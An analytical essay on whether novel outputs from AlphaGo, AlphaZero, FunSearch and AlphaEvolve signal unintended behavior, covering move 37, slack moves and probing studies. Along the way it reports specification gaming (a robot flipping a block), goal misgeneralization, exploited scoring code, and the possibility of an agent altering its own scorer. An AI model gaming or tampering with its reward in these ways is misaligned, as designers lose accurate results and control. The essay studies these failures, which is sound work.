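# Superhuman Game Play and AI Discoveries as Evidence on Whether Novel Outputs Bring Unintended Behavior

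## What counts as a novel output and as unintended behavior

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve are AI systems from Google DeepMind. AlphaGo and AlphaZero play board games. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve write computer programs, mostly to solve problems in mathematics and computer science. Each has produced a move, strategy, program or mathematical object that appeared in no earlier human record. That makes them early evidence in AI safety on whether a system's behavior stays within what its designers wanted when it produces something no human has produced. The answer depends a good deal on what counts as new and what counts as unwanted, and people use both words loosely.

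### The four systems

AlphaGo played Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's pieces. It beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) reports that AlphaGo first trained to predict human moves, using 30 million positions, and then improved through self-play, or games against itself. In those games it received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and zero at every point before the end.

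AlphaZero (December 2017) was trained without human games. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and started it from random play in each. The reward was again the result of the game, with 0 for a draw. Two months earlier, a Go-only predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, had already learned without human examples, and Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, credited it with "unconventional strategies and creative new moves".

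Google DeepMind announced FunSearch, a program search method, on December 14, 2023. A large language model repeatedly rewrites a short function, a scoring program runs each version, and the best versions go back into the prompt for the next round. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues left the language model unchanged throughout, so a "reward" in FunSearch means that a high-scoring program stays in the pool and serves as an example for later ones.

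AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, applies the same idea to whole files of code. Google DeepMind (2025) announced results including a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, improving on an algorithm from 1969. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) have the user define the reward by writing a function that gives each candidate solution one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then searches for code that makes those scores as high as possible.

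The designers wanted novelty in all four cases. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo* that the goal was to "beat the best human players, not just mimic them". A departure from human practice was therefore never a failure in itself, and does not by itself count as unintended behavior.

### Output novelty and input novelty

Output novelty means that a system produces something absent from, or very rare in, the human record it could have learned from. Input novelty means that a system encounters a situation unlike those it trained on. The word "novel" covers both, which invites confusion because either can easily occur without the other.

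Go players usually open in the corners, and over centuries they have worked out standard corner sequences, called joseki. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues) reports that AlphaGo Zero found several of these sequences by itself and later preferred variants that were "previously unknown". Every game begins with four open corners, so AlphaGo Zero produced these new variants in response to one of the most ordinary inputs in Go. AlphaGo's famous move 37 against Lee Sedol also came in a normal game.

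(Input novelty has to mean "unlike the training situations" and not merely "never seen before". Go has around 10^170 possible board configurations, so most positions past the opening are ones that no program has met exactly.)

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the reverse case, in which a new input leads to a familiar output that is still unintended. An agent in a simulated 3D landscape earned reward for visiting colored spheres in the right order. During training, a second bot, the "expert", walked the correct route, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong route. The agent followed it as it had in training and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its past rewards.

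So unintended behavior does not require output novelty. Whether output novelty makes it more likely is harder to settle, partly because a system's own actions can create new inputs for it. Shah and colleagues show this in a small grid world where an agent earns reward for apples, loses reward when monsters catch it, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters. They trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, when monsters are nearly always present, and tested it on episodes of 200. In the longer episodes, the agent often destroyed every monster, which put it in a situation that was rare in its training. It then kept collecting useless shields when it could have been collecting apples. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, did not have this problem. A Go program that plays novel moves also creates unfamiliar positions, but self-play gives it some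 protection because those positions become part of its training.

### Grades of output novelty

Outputs can be novel to different degrees, and the weakest degree is rarity. Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone playing AlphaGo's move 37 at 1 in 10,000. People also produce rare outputs: Google DeepMind gives the same figure for Lee Sedol's move 78 two games later, which helped him to his only win of the match.

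An output is novel in a stronger sense if it is absent from the human record. The unknown joseki variants meet this standard, as do mathematical constructions that beat every published one. Romera-Paredes and colleagues argue that surpassing the best known result on an established open problem is a clear sign that a language model did not retrieve the result from its training data. This addresses the concern that a model trained on an enormous amount of text could be repeating something obscure. The argument is good for problems that specialists follow closely, though it relies on the specialists knowing their own literature.

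The strongest grade is an output that does not simply recombine known pieces. The usual candidate is FunSearch's work on cap sets. A cap set is a collection of points, each a list of the numbers 0, 1 and 2, in which no three points lie on a line. For lists of length eight, the previous record came from an elaborate combination of smaller cap sets. FunSearch started from a function that treated every point alike and found a larger set, of 512 points, without being given a way to combine small cap sets into larger ones. But Romera-Paredes and colleagues note that parts of the construction are "strikingly similar" to a known cap set in six dimensions. The method also prompts the language model with two earlier programs at a time to produce a better one, which is a sort of recombination of code. This grade therefore looks more like one end of a scale than a clearly separate class.

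The degree of novelty affects how easily experts can check an output. They can compare a rare move with its precedents, but they may have little besides the score to judge a construction unlike any in the literature.

### Unintended behavior

Unintended behavior is behavior that defeats the designers' purpose, whether or not it scores well. Behavior that merely surprises people does not count, because surprise depends on what they expected.

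In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare move 37 with another surprising solution, found by a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face, and it raised that face by flipping the block upside down instead of stacking it. Krakovna and colleagues place the two solutions on one spectrum, according to how correctly the designers had specified the task, and concede that there is no objective way to tell desirable solutions from undesirable ones.

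The concession seems too generous for these two examples. The people who built the robot wanted a stacked block, and we can confirm that by asking them. The difficulty is real when nobody settled the purpose beforehand, or when different people have different purposes. If an algorithm exploits a bug in an old video game, a researcher testing whether it can maximize points has no complaint, but someone who wants the game played properly does. Whether behavior is unintended therefore always depends on the particular designer and aim. This is easy to judge for AlphaGo, since the aim was to win at Go.

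Plain errors belong in a separate category. A Go program that blunders and loses has also failed its designers, but the blunder doesn't suggest that it was pursuing any goal other than winning. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on risks from advanced AI, distinguishes mistakes from misalignment in this way and predicts that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, will drastically reduce mistakes.

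The spheres agent showed both kinds of failure. When Shah and colleagues flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When it followed the anti-expert, it navigated an obstacle course skilfully but headed for the wrong targets. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls incompetence in a new situation capability misgeneralization, and competent pursuit of an unintended goal goal misgeneralization. Better planning ability tends to fix capability misgeneralization but can make goal misgeneralization worse, because the system pursues the wrong goal more competently. Goal misgeneralization also did more damage in this case, since the agent that followed the anti-expert scored far below zero, while one wandering at random among the spheres would usually have scored 0 or 1.

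Shah and colleagues define "pursuing a goal" only in terms of behavior. A system meets their definition when what it does looks like a good solution to some task other than the intended one, and it is able to do the intended task. The definition does not require the system to have a desire or an internal representation of a goal.

A system can become competent at the wrong thing in two well-known ways. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes goal misspecification, where the training objective fails to capture what people want, as with the Lego block. Its example of the other, goal misgeneralization, is an agent that earns reward if and only if it collects a coin. During training the coin was at the end of the level, so the agent learned to run there. The reward rule was already correct, so rewriting it would not have helped. The two problems can also occur together.

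In practice it can be hard to tell incompetence from a wrong goal by looking at one failure. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, propose a measurement based on repetition. They run a model on the same task at least 30 times and split its error in the standard statistical way:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the part of the error that recurs in every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. "Error-incoherence" is variance's share of the total error. A model that gives the same wrong answer 30 times has an error-incoherence of 0, and the value rises toward 1 as its mistakes become less consistent. Across science questions, coding tasks and safety questionnaires, the tested models (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family) became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or acted. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller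 ones on easy questions but less coherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisier.

This is useful, but high bias is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than it might appear. A model that has learned a false fact will repeat it in every run without pursuing any goal, so consistent errors can come from a false belief as well as from a competently pursued wrong goal.

### Scorers and action spaces

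The scorer and the action space explain much of the four systems' behavior. The scorer is the rule or code that assigns a number to an output, which determines what training reinforces or what a search keeps. The action space is the set of things the system can do.

In Go, the scorer applies the rules to the finished game, and winning under those rules is what the designers wanted. The programs choose moves with the help of learned estimates of who is ahead, which can be wrong even though the final scoring is not. FunSearch's scorer for cap sets matches its designers' goal almost as closely. It is a few lines of code that return the size of the proposed set if it is a cap set and return nothing otherwise.

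Most tasks do not come with a scorer like that. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's evaluator as a "fitness function" that the user typically provides, so its quality depends on the user. Novikov and colleagues say that this function is usually very simple for mathematical problems. They let a language model grade desirable properties that they say are hard to capture in code, such as a program's simplicity. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months finding out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions. Their first scorers evidently left out things they cared about.

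Such a gap can become a loophole, a way to score highly without achieving what the scorer was written to measure. The flipped Lego block is one example, and AlphaEvolve's developers have reported others in their scoring code.

The width of an action space depends on what the actions can affect, and the number of options is a poor guide to it. A Go player has roughly 250 legal moves per turn over about 150 turns, so the number of possible games is astronomical, but every move either puts a stone on the board or passes. No sequence of moves alters the rules, the clock or the code that declares the winner. FunSearch has somewhat more room, since it writes 10 to 20 lines of Python inside a fixed frame, and the system discards any program that exceeds its time or memory limits or returns an invalid result. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines in any programming language.

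Krakovna and colleagues point out that an agent acting in the real world could alter its own scorer, because the scorer is a file on some computer or a preference in somebody's head. They note that designers' common assumption that a system cannot do this holds only for an agent confined to a simulator.

### Two readings, and what the evidence can show

The four systems went well past human knowledge and still did what their designers wanted. The hopeful reading is that novelty does not by itself bring unintended behavior. On the worried reading, the systems behaved as intended because their scorers were close to exact and their action spaces were narrow, so the same inventiveness would be dangerous with a vague goal and more freedom.

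The evidence on this is uneven. Records of play show whether strange moves helped to win, but people remember and study the spectacular games, and nobody controlled the conditions. In experiments on trained networks, researchers control the conditions by choosing the inputs, but they learn about only one network at a time. A verified discovery shows that an output met its stated criterion but reveals very little about the candidates that the search discarded. FunSearch drew on the order of a million samples from its language model to get its results.

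Developers' reports of exploited scoring code prove that loopholes occur in practice, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because developers publish only the cases they notice and find interesting. Incidents with language-model agents come closest to the conditions that the worried reading is about, but those agents differ from AlphaGo in their training and tasks as well as their freedom, so it is hard to attribute the difference in behavior to freedom alone. The evidence therefore leaves open to argument how much good behavior under a tight scorer and a narrow action space should raise confidence in systems that have neither.

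## Records of play by AlphaGo and AlphaZero

Professionals called several of AlphaGo's moves mistakes, and were right about some of them. Identifying the real mistakes requires some knowledge of how the program picks a move. The published method is simple enough to follow by hand.

### Training AlphaGo

Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo in three stages. The first produced a policy network, a neural network that gives each possible move a probability. The roughly 30 million training positions came from 160,000 games between strong players on KGS, an internet Go server. Training raised the probability of the move the human had chosen in each position. On positions it had not seen, the move the network rated most probable matched the human's 57 percent of the time, compared with 44.4 percent for the best earlier program.

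In the second stage, the researchers had a copy of this network play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, so that it would not learn to beat only the latest one. Training made moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After a day of this training on 50 graphics processors, the copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original network.

The third stage produced a value network, which estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers first tried training it on the human games, but it memorized their results because consecutive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner. They then generated 30 million games of self-play. In each game, the human-trained network played up to a random point, the program made one random legal move, and the self-play network finished the game. The researchers kept only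 the position immediately after the random move, so almost all the training positions contained a move that no sensible player would have made. They said they did this to vary the data, but it probably also helped the network judge moves outside human practice.

The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 had larger networks than the published program. Its value network learned from fast games that the complete program played against itself, and the team repeated this process several times. Silver and colleagues write in their paper on AlphaGo Zero that the two versions were similar in most other ways.

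### How the search can pick an improbable move

AlphaGo chooses each move by tree search, running thousands of simulations rather than simply playing the move its policy network rates highest. Each simulation follows one line of play from the current position until it reaches the edge of what the search has explored. AlphaGo then scores the position there in two ways. The value network estimates the outcome, and a much cruder program, which needs only two millionths of a second per move, plays the game to the end to produce a winner, which Go programmers call a rollout. AlphaGo averages the two scores and credits the result to every move along the line. When the search ends, it plays the move that was tried in the most simulations.

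At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo takes the move with the highest total of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average result of the simulations that have tried the move. It runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so 0 means an even game and 0.10 means a 55 percent chance of winning. P is the policy network's probability for the move, n is the number of simulations that have tried that move, and N is the number that have passed through the position. The constant c was 5.

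The second term is a bonus for exploring. It starts out proportional to the policy network's probability for the move and shrinks each time a simulation tries that move. It grows slowly when simulations don't try the move, because N keeps rising while n stays the same.

Silver and colleagues took P, the prior probability of each move, from the network trained on human games, although the self-play network was the stronger player. They write that the human-trained network worked better in the search, presumably because people consider a more diverse range of promising moves. AlphaGo therefore looks first at moves that people would be likely to play. Q, the estimated value of each move, comes largely from self-play, and it outweighs P after enough simulations.

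Suppose that two moves matter in some position. The policy network gives move A a probability of 0.3, and A's simulations average 0.10. It gives move B a probability of 0.0001, and B starts with a value of 0 because no simulation has tried it. Nearly all the simulations go to A at first. After N of them the totals are approximately

A: 0.10 + 1.5 / √N

B: 0.0005 × √N

B's total catches up with A's, at 0.107, when √N reaches about 214, which takes about 46,000 simulations. The search then tries B in the next simulation.

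If this simulation of B returns 0.25, B's average becomes 0.25 and its bonus halves to about 0.05. Its total of 0.30 is well above A's, so B gets the next simulation too. If B's simulations keep returning 0.25, its bonus fades but its total never falls below 0.25, so A gets no more simulations for a very long time. If the search stopped here, AlphaGo would still play A, because A leads by 46,000 simulations. B needs roughly another 46,000 to catch up, which would bring the search's total to about 92,000. AlphaGo extends the search when the move with the most simulations does not have the highest average.

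The result of the first trial matters a lot. If an unlucky rollout had returned −0.10 for B, the search would not have tried B again until it had run about 650,000 simulations.

(These figures exaggerate the delay. AlphaGo flattened the policy network's probabilities before using them, by raising each to the power 0.67 and rescaling. That turns 0.0001 into something like 0.001, and B would get its first trial after roughly 900 simulations.)

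AlphaGo searched about 60,000 positions a second, so it had time for such waits when choosing its own next move. It often lacked the time several moves deeper in the tree, where each position gets a small share of the simulations and the search may never try an improbable reply.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played move 37 in the second game against Lee, on March 10, 2016. It was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it down toward the edge of the board. Shoulder hits are ordinary moves, but David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, says in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast that players learn from a very young age to play them only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played this one on the fifth, which is usually thought to let the opponent take too much territory along the edge.

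One commentator called Move 37 "a very strange move", and the other thought it was a mistake, according to *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* (2016). Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to respond. Fan Hui, who by then was advising AlphaGo's developers, said that he had never seen a human play such a move, and that it was beautiful. Silver recalls that some players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made an error.

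Silver understood the purpose of the move no better than the commentators did. After the game he looked up the calculation in the control room and found the figure of 1 in 10,000, which is the policy network's estimate of the chance that a human would choose the move in that position. *The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* infers from this that AlphaGo "knew" no professional would play it, which reads too much into one number in a search formula.

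The number also applies to professionals only loosely, because the human games came from a public server whose strong players were mostly amateurs. The 57 percent accuracy is for the network's top choice of move and is little evidence of how well it estimates very small probabilities. Improbable moves are also common, since strong players would, for good reason, never consider most of the legal moves in a position. Move 37 stood out from other improbable moves because the search also gave it a high value.

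The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* (2017) argues that the move needed a very high value to overcome its low probability, and that the value network must have supplied it, because the rollouts imitate human play. The claim about the value network is plausible, but the post overstates how high the value had to be, since in the worked example B prevails with a 62.5 percent chance of winning against A's 55. The post also asks whether the search might never have tried the move. The √N in the formula guarantees that the search will eventually try every legal move, but it may run out of time first. Training also involved chance at several points, so a second AlphaGo trained on the same human games might not have played move 37.

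Accounts differ on whether move 37 won the game. Silver says it did. An Younggil, a professional who analyzed the match, called the move rare and intriguing, but he thought Lee's answer was exquisite and judged that control changed hands several times before the endgame. Lee said he never felt he was leading. Either way, the move surprised nearly everyone and was at least extremely rare in human play. AlphaGo chose it for its estimated chance of winning, and winning was what the designers wanted.

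Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game 4, so the number measures only how unusual a move is for human players. The low figure for move 78 was also a problem for AlphaGo, because its search relied on the human-trained network to predict the opponent's replies as well as to suggest its own moves.

### Moves that gave points away

Late in game 2, AlphaGo's move 167 seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and commentators thought it was a blatant mistake. AlphaGo played other slack moves like this, which gained fewer points than an obvious alternative.

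The objective explains them. AlphaGo's reward depended only on who won, so a win by half a point counted exactly as much as a win by fifty. Suppose that one move leads to a 20-point win with 80 percent probability and another to a win by a point and a half with 99 percent probability. On the search's scale the first is worth 0.60 and the second 0.98, and AlphaGo takes the second. The margins don't enter the calculation. (*The mystery behind AlphaGo's Move 37* has this wrong, as it equates the reward in training with "the most territory on the board". A program with that reward would have gone for the 20 points.)

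Hassabis gave the same explanation in 2017, after AlphaGo won its first game against Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player. According to Slashdot's *Google's AlphaGo AI Defeats the World's Best Human Go Player*, he said the developers had programmed AlphaGo to maximize its chances of winning, whatever the margin. An Younggil suggested reading a move that looks slack as a declaration of victory.

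These moves were surprising but intended, because the developers had set winning as the goal and the moves made winning more likely, at least by the program's own estimate. People found them strange because human players try to build a large lead. A large lead protects them against later blunders, so they treat it as a proxy for a safe win, and after years of practice it can look like the aim of the game.

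Giving up points when ahead makes sense only if AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning is accurate. If the true chance is 80 percent when the estimate is 99, AlphaGo has given up points without securing the win. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reports that Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, hoped AlphaGo would become a study tool. But a student who wants to learn which endgame move gains the most points would get bad advice from a program that does not favor larger margins once it is ahead.

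### Game 4

AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of game 4. Then Lee played move 78, wedging a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the center. Gu Li, another leading professional, called it a divine move and said he hadn't foreseen it. AlphaGo answered badly at move 79 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent. That estimate didn't collapse until around move 87. AlphaGo then played very poor moves up to move 101 and resigned after move 180.

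David Ormerod, who covered the match for the website Go Game Guru, attributed the failure to tree search, because a program that spends few simulations on unlikely lines can miss an important one. The search formula lends some support to this explanation. A reply with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is among the last that a simulation tries, and one poor result can keep the search from trying it again.

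That can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo's estimate stayed too high for several moves after Lee had played the stone, when it no longer had to guess where he would put it. Either the follow-up moves were also improbable enough for the search to neglect, or the value network misjudged the position.

Silver's account makes a misjudgment the more likely explanation. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that in about one game in five, AlphaGo developed what his team called a "delusion", a gap in its knowledge of a position that lasted for tens of moves. Without a delusion, it seemed to play far beyond any human. The team knew this before the match, and Silver predicted a 4–1 score because of it.

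The moves after 87 need a separate explanation, because AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had become accurate by then. In *Wishful Thinking*, Kierulf identifies moves 87 and 161 as threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost AlphaGo points or future options. Kierulf attributes them to the same objective that produced the slack moves, maximizing the chance of winning. This objective worked well while that chance was good, but the quality of play deteriorated sharply once it dropped.

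When every sound line was losing, AlphaGo probably chose threats that work only if the opponent overlooks the obvious answer, because its simulated opponent sometimes overlooked it. In the published version of AlphaGo, half of each evaluation came from rollouts, played by a program that matched human moves only 24 percent of the time. Such a program would quite often miss obvious answers that Lee saw. A program designed to maximize its margin would have favored moves that reduced the loss.

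Move 79 and the moves from 87 to 101 were plain errors. AlphaGo was still playing to win, with bad predictions.

Game 5 was harder to classify. Redmond thought AlphaGo's move 48 looked like a mistake, similar to the one in game 4. Hassabis wrote that an early move looked like a mistake but "could have been a creative and effective new move", and he also said after the game that AlphaGo had made a bad mistake early on. Silver's team was convinced it was watching another delusion. AlphaGo estimated throughout the game that it was winning, and it did win.

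Silver concluded that designers have to trust a system once its judgment exceeds their own. Game 4, two days earlier, supports the opposite conclusion. In both games the program's estimate was high and some observers had doubts. The estimate was badly wrong in game 4 but right in the later game, and the rest of play settled the question each time.

### What DeepMind changed

Silver attributed the delusions to several sources, including the human data and the search algorithm, and his remedy was more reinforcement learning. If the program overestimates a position in self-play, it loses the game, and training then lowers its estimate for similar positions.

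A later version, AlphaGo Master, beat top professionals 60–0 in online games in January 2017. AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and no rollouts, then beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0, under the same time controls as in Seoul. Silver and colleagues report that a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11.

A program that lost one game in five would win 60 in a row less than once in half a million attempts, so AlphaGo was clearly no longer having delusions at the old rate. But 60 straight wins are compatible with a loss rate of up to about 5 percent, and none of these opponents had trained specifically to find AlphaGo's weaknesses. Silver conceded on the Lex Fridman Podcast that correcting one error can lead to another. He argued that self-improvement still eventually leads to perfect play if the program has enough capacity to represent every position separately. No neural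 network can do that for Go, so his argument offers little assurance about any actual program. Researchers later beat strong Go programs with adversarial policies, which are players trained to exploit one particular opponent.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero uses AlphaGo Zero's training method with few changes. A single network outputs both move probabilities and a value for the position. At each position in a self-play game, the program runs a search and picks a move based on how many simulations tried each option. Training then shifts the network's probabilities toward each move's share of the simulations, and its value toward the game's final result. The next games start from the improved network.

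Discoveries can accumulate in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero because a move that the search favors starts from a higher probability next time. In AlphaGo, the human-trained network stayed fixed, so a move like move 37 would start from a tiny probability every time it came up.

The search still needs help to try the move once. AlphaGo Zero ran only 1,600 simulations per move in training. In the earlier example, B's bonus would have reached only 0.02 by then, too low against A's 0.10 for the search to try B even once. Silver and colleagues therefore mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search, with a weight of one quarter. If B happened to receive a tenth of the noise, its probability would rise to 0.025, and the search would try it after about a dozen other simulations. The designers of these programs made them try some moves that the network rated poorly, and relied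 on the search to reject most of them.

AlphaGo Zero's play differed from that of humans. The researchers trained an identical network to imitate human experts, and it predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. AlphaGo Zero was also surprisingly late to learn ladders, which are capturing sequences that can run across the whole board. Human beginners are taught them in their first lessons.

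In chess, AlphaZero's main opponent was Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program of the time. The 2017 preprint on AlphaZero reported 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses over 100 games. Critics objected that Stockfish had played with little memory and a fixed minute per move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) responded with a 1,000-game match under tournament-like conditions, reported in *A General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm that Masters Chess, Shogi, and Go through Self-Play*. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew 839, taking 57 percent of the points. This was a clear victory, but a much closer one than talk of a revolution in chess might suggest.

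AlphaZero's style of chess attracted more attention than its results. Chess players usually value a pawn at one point, a knight or bishop at three, a rook at five and a queen at nine, but AlphaZero was never given these values. In *Game Changer* (2019), the grandmaster Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan describe how it gave up pawns and pieces without soon winning them back, to make its other pieces more active and cramp its opponent. They also describe how it often advanced a pawn on the outermost file toward the enemy king.

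Most of these ideas had precedents in human play. Nineteenth-century masters sacrificed freely for an attack, and Tigran Petrosian, world champion in the 1960s, was famous for giving up a rook for a bishop or knight to get a lasting positional advantage. AlphaZero's sacrifices are best seen as a revival of an idea that had become less common as players learned to check their plans against programs that valued material highly. Bent Larsen, a Danish grandmaster of Petrosian's time, liked to push his rook's pawns. AlphaZero used these advances in a newer way, playing them earlier and more often than grandmasters did and sometimes leaving the pawn next to the enemy king for the rest of the game, with no immediate attack in view. In the opening, it mostly rediscovered what people already played. According to the preprint, it found all twelve of the most popular human openings during self-play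 and played each of them frequently at some stage.

MIT Technology Review's *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own* (2019) credits AlphaZero with discovering "strategies that it took humans millennia to develop", which means that humans already had them. If novelty means absence from the human record, the case for it is therefore weaker in chess than in Go. AlphaZero's games were still useful to players. Silver said that Magnus Carlsen, world champion at the time, had apparently attributed his own improvement to studying them.

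AlphaZero's sacrifices in chess looked wrong for the same reason as AlphaGo's slack moves in Go. People use material in chess and margin in Go as proxies for winning, but neither program was rewarded for either. The sacrifices were therefore intended behavior, even though they surprised people.

### What a game record can show

A record of play consists of legal moves and a result. When the result is what the designers cared about, the record is good evidence that a program can make strange moves and still succeed at its intended task, over many games and against strong opponents. AlphaGo's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol in Seoul is evidence against the view that inhuman moves are in themselves a sign of a program going wrong.

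A wrong goal could in principle show up in legal moves. Silver and colleagues published a game that AlphaGo Zero played after three hours of training, in which it "focuses greedily on capturing stones, much like a human beginner". On its own, that game looks like the play of a program whose goal is to capture stones. The greedy play disappeared with more training, because greedy captures lose games and training rewarded only wins.

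A wrong goal is hard to detect from game records if it never makes the program lose. Lee resigned in all four games he lost, so a program that aimed to make its opponents resign, rather than to win, could have left the same record. There is no reason to think AlphaGo had that goal, but the games can't rule it out. To tell the two goals apart, someone would have to create a situation in which they lead to different moves, which rarely happens in a match where both players are trying to win.

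The record also depends on which games are counted. DeepMind's 5–0 result against Fan Hui covers only the formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games they played that week with less time to think. Silver and colleagues report these games, but few retellings include them.

AlphaGo had no legal move that could interfere with the clock or the counting of the score, so the absence of tampering in its games is not evidence that it would have avoided tampering if it could.

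## Experiments on game-playing networks

A match record contains only the positions the two players reached. Researchers with access to the program can put it in any position, examine the numbers inside its network, or train an opponent specifically to beat it. Some have used this access to study whether people can understand the novel play, since telling what a strange move is for requires some understanding of it. Others have looked for positions unlike those in training and recorded what superhuman programs do there.

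### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess without seeing a human game, so its network might have come to rely on ideas that mean nothing to a chess player. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested this with linear probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*. For each position, every layer of the network produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The researchers chose the weights so that the total came as close as possible to a quantity chess players care about, such as how freely the pieces can move. If the same weights also work on new positions, the layer holds that information in a form that a simple weighted sum can recover.

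The team fitted each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on other positions. Some of the concepts came from the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. The team wrote another 116 itself, such as whether a player still has both bishops. It also ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check that the probes were not computing the concepts entirely by themselves.

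Many concepts were easy to read from the trained network and hard to read from either of those baselines. Many of these became readable after about 32,000 of the million training steps. The researchers also measured how much each piece contributed to the network's estimate of who would win. After 128,000 steps, the values were close to those in chess books, which nobody had given to AlphaZero. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a coauthor, compared games between versions from different stages of training before he saw any of these results. He described a similar order of learning, with piece values first and king safety later.

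This makes AlphaZero less alien than its sacrifices suggested. But people supplied all the positions and concepts, so the experiment could find only ideas that AlphaZero shares with us. There are signs that it also has ideas we don't. Stockfish's score for threats became harder to read from the network late in training, as AlphaZero grew stronger. When the team used an automatic method to split the activations into recurring patterns, most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. A probe also can't show that the network uses information to choose its moves, only that the information is there.

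McGrath and colleagues also compared how opening preferences changed in AlphaZero and in human play. White has 20 possible first moves. The untrained network rated them all about equally, and by the end of training its preferences had narrowed to about the variety of an even choice among seven. Human choices became more varied over time. In recorded games from before 1800, players nearly always advanced the king's pawn, but by the late twentieth century their choices were about as varied as an even choice among four.

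Separate training runs also differed from each other. In the Ruy Lopez, a chess opening, Black has two replies that experts consider about equally good. Two of four AlphaZero runs put at least 85 percent of their probability on the first reply, and the other two put a similar share on the second reply. So a program's departure from human practice may be an accident of its training run rather than a discovery.

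### Concepts missing from human games

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that the probes could not find. They started with positions from AlphaZero's own games in which two versions of the program chose different moves. The versions differed by 75 Elo points, so the stronger one would score about 61 percent against the weaker. The choice of move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training.

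In each position, AlphaZero's tree search produces a preferred line of play and a number of inferior ones. The researchers looked for a list of weights v, one for each activation in a layer, that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the layer's activations after t moves of the preferred line, z⁻ₜ is the same for an inferior line, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Of the lists of weights that satisfy the condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weight, which tends to leave most of the weights at zero. A "concept" in this study is therefore a quantity that stays higher along AlphaZero's plan than along the alternatives. They reversed the inequality for things that a good plan avoids.

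This procedure produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar. To test for usefulness, the researchers started with an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of a concept's test positions. They trained it on other examples of the concept and checked whether it improved on the test positions. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

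Then came the test for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network. From each set of activations they computed a list of basic patterns that can be mixed to rebuild it, and they tried to rebuild the concept from each list:

novelty = error with the human patterns − error with AlphaZero's patterns

They kept a concept only if this number was positive however many patterns they allowed. That removed another 27.1 percent of what remained.

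The measure does not depend on anyone's opinion, but it is weaker than it sounds. It shows only that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than it fits grandmasters' games, when AlphaZero's own network represents both. It does not compare the concept with chess literature or search for it in old games. Because the researchers extracted the concepts from AlphaZero's games, even a familiar idea might fit those games a little better.

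In one of their examples that passed the test, a grandmaster wanted to develop a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Although the detour seems to lose time, the pawn's advance weakened the shelter of Black's king, so White could give up the queen for a knight and a bishop several moves later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice loses. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both old ideas in chess, and say that the novelty is in combining them.

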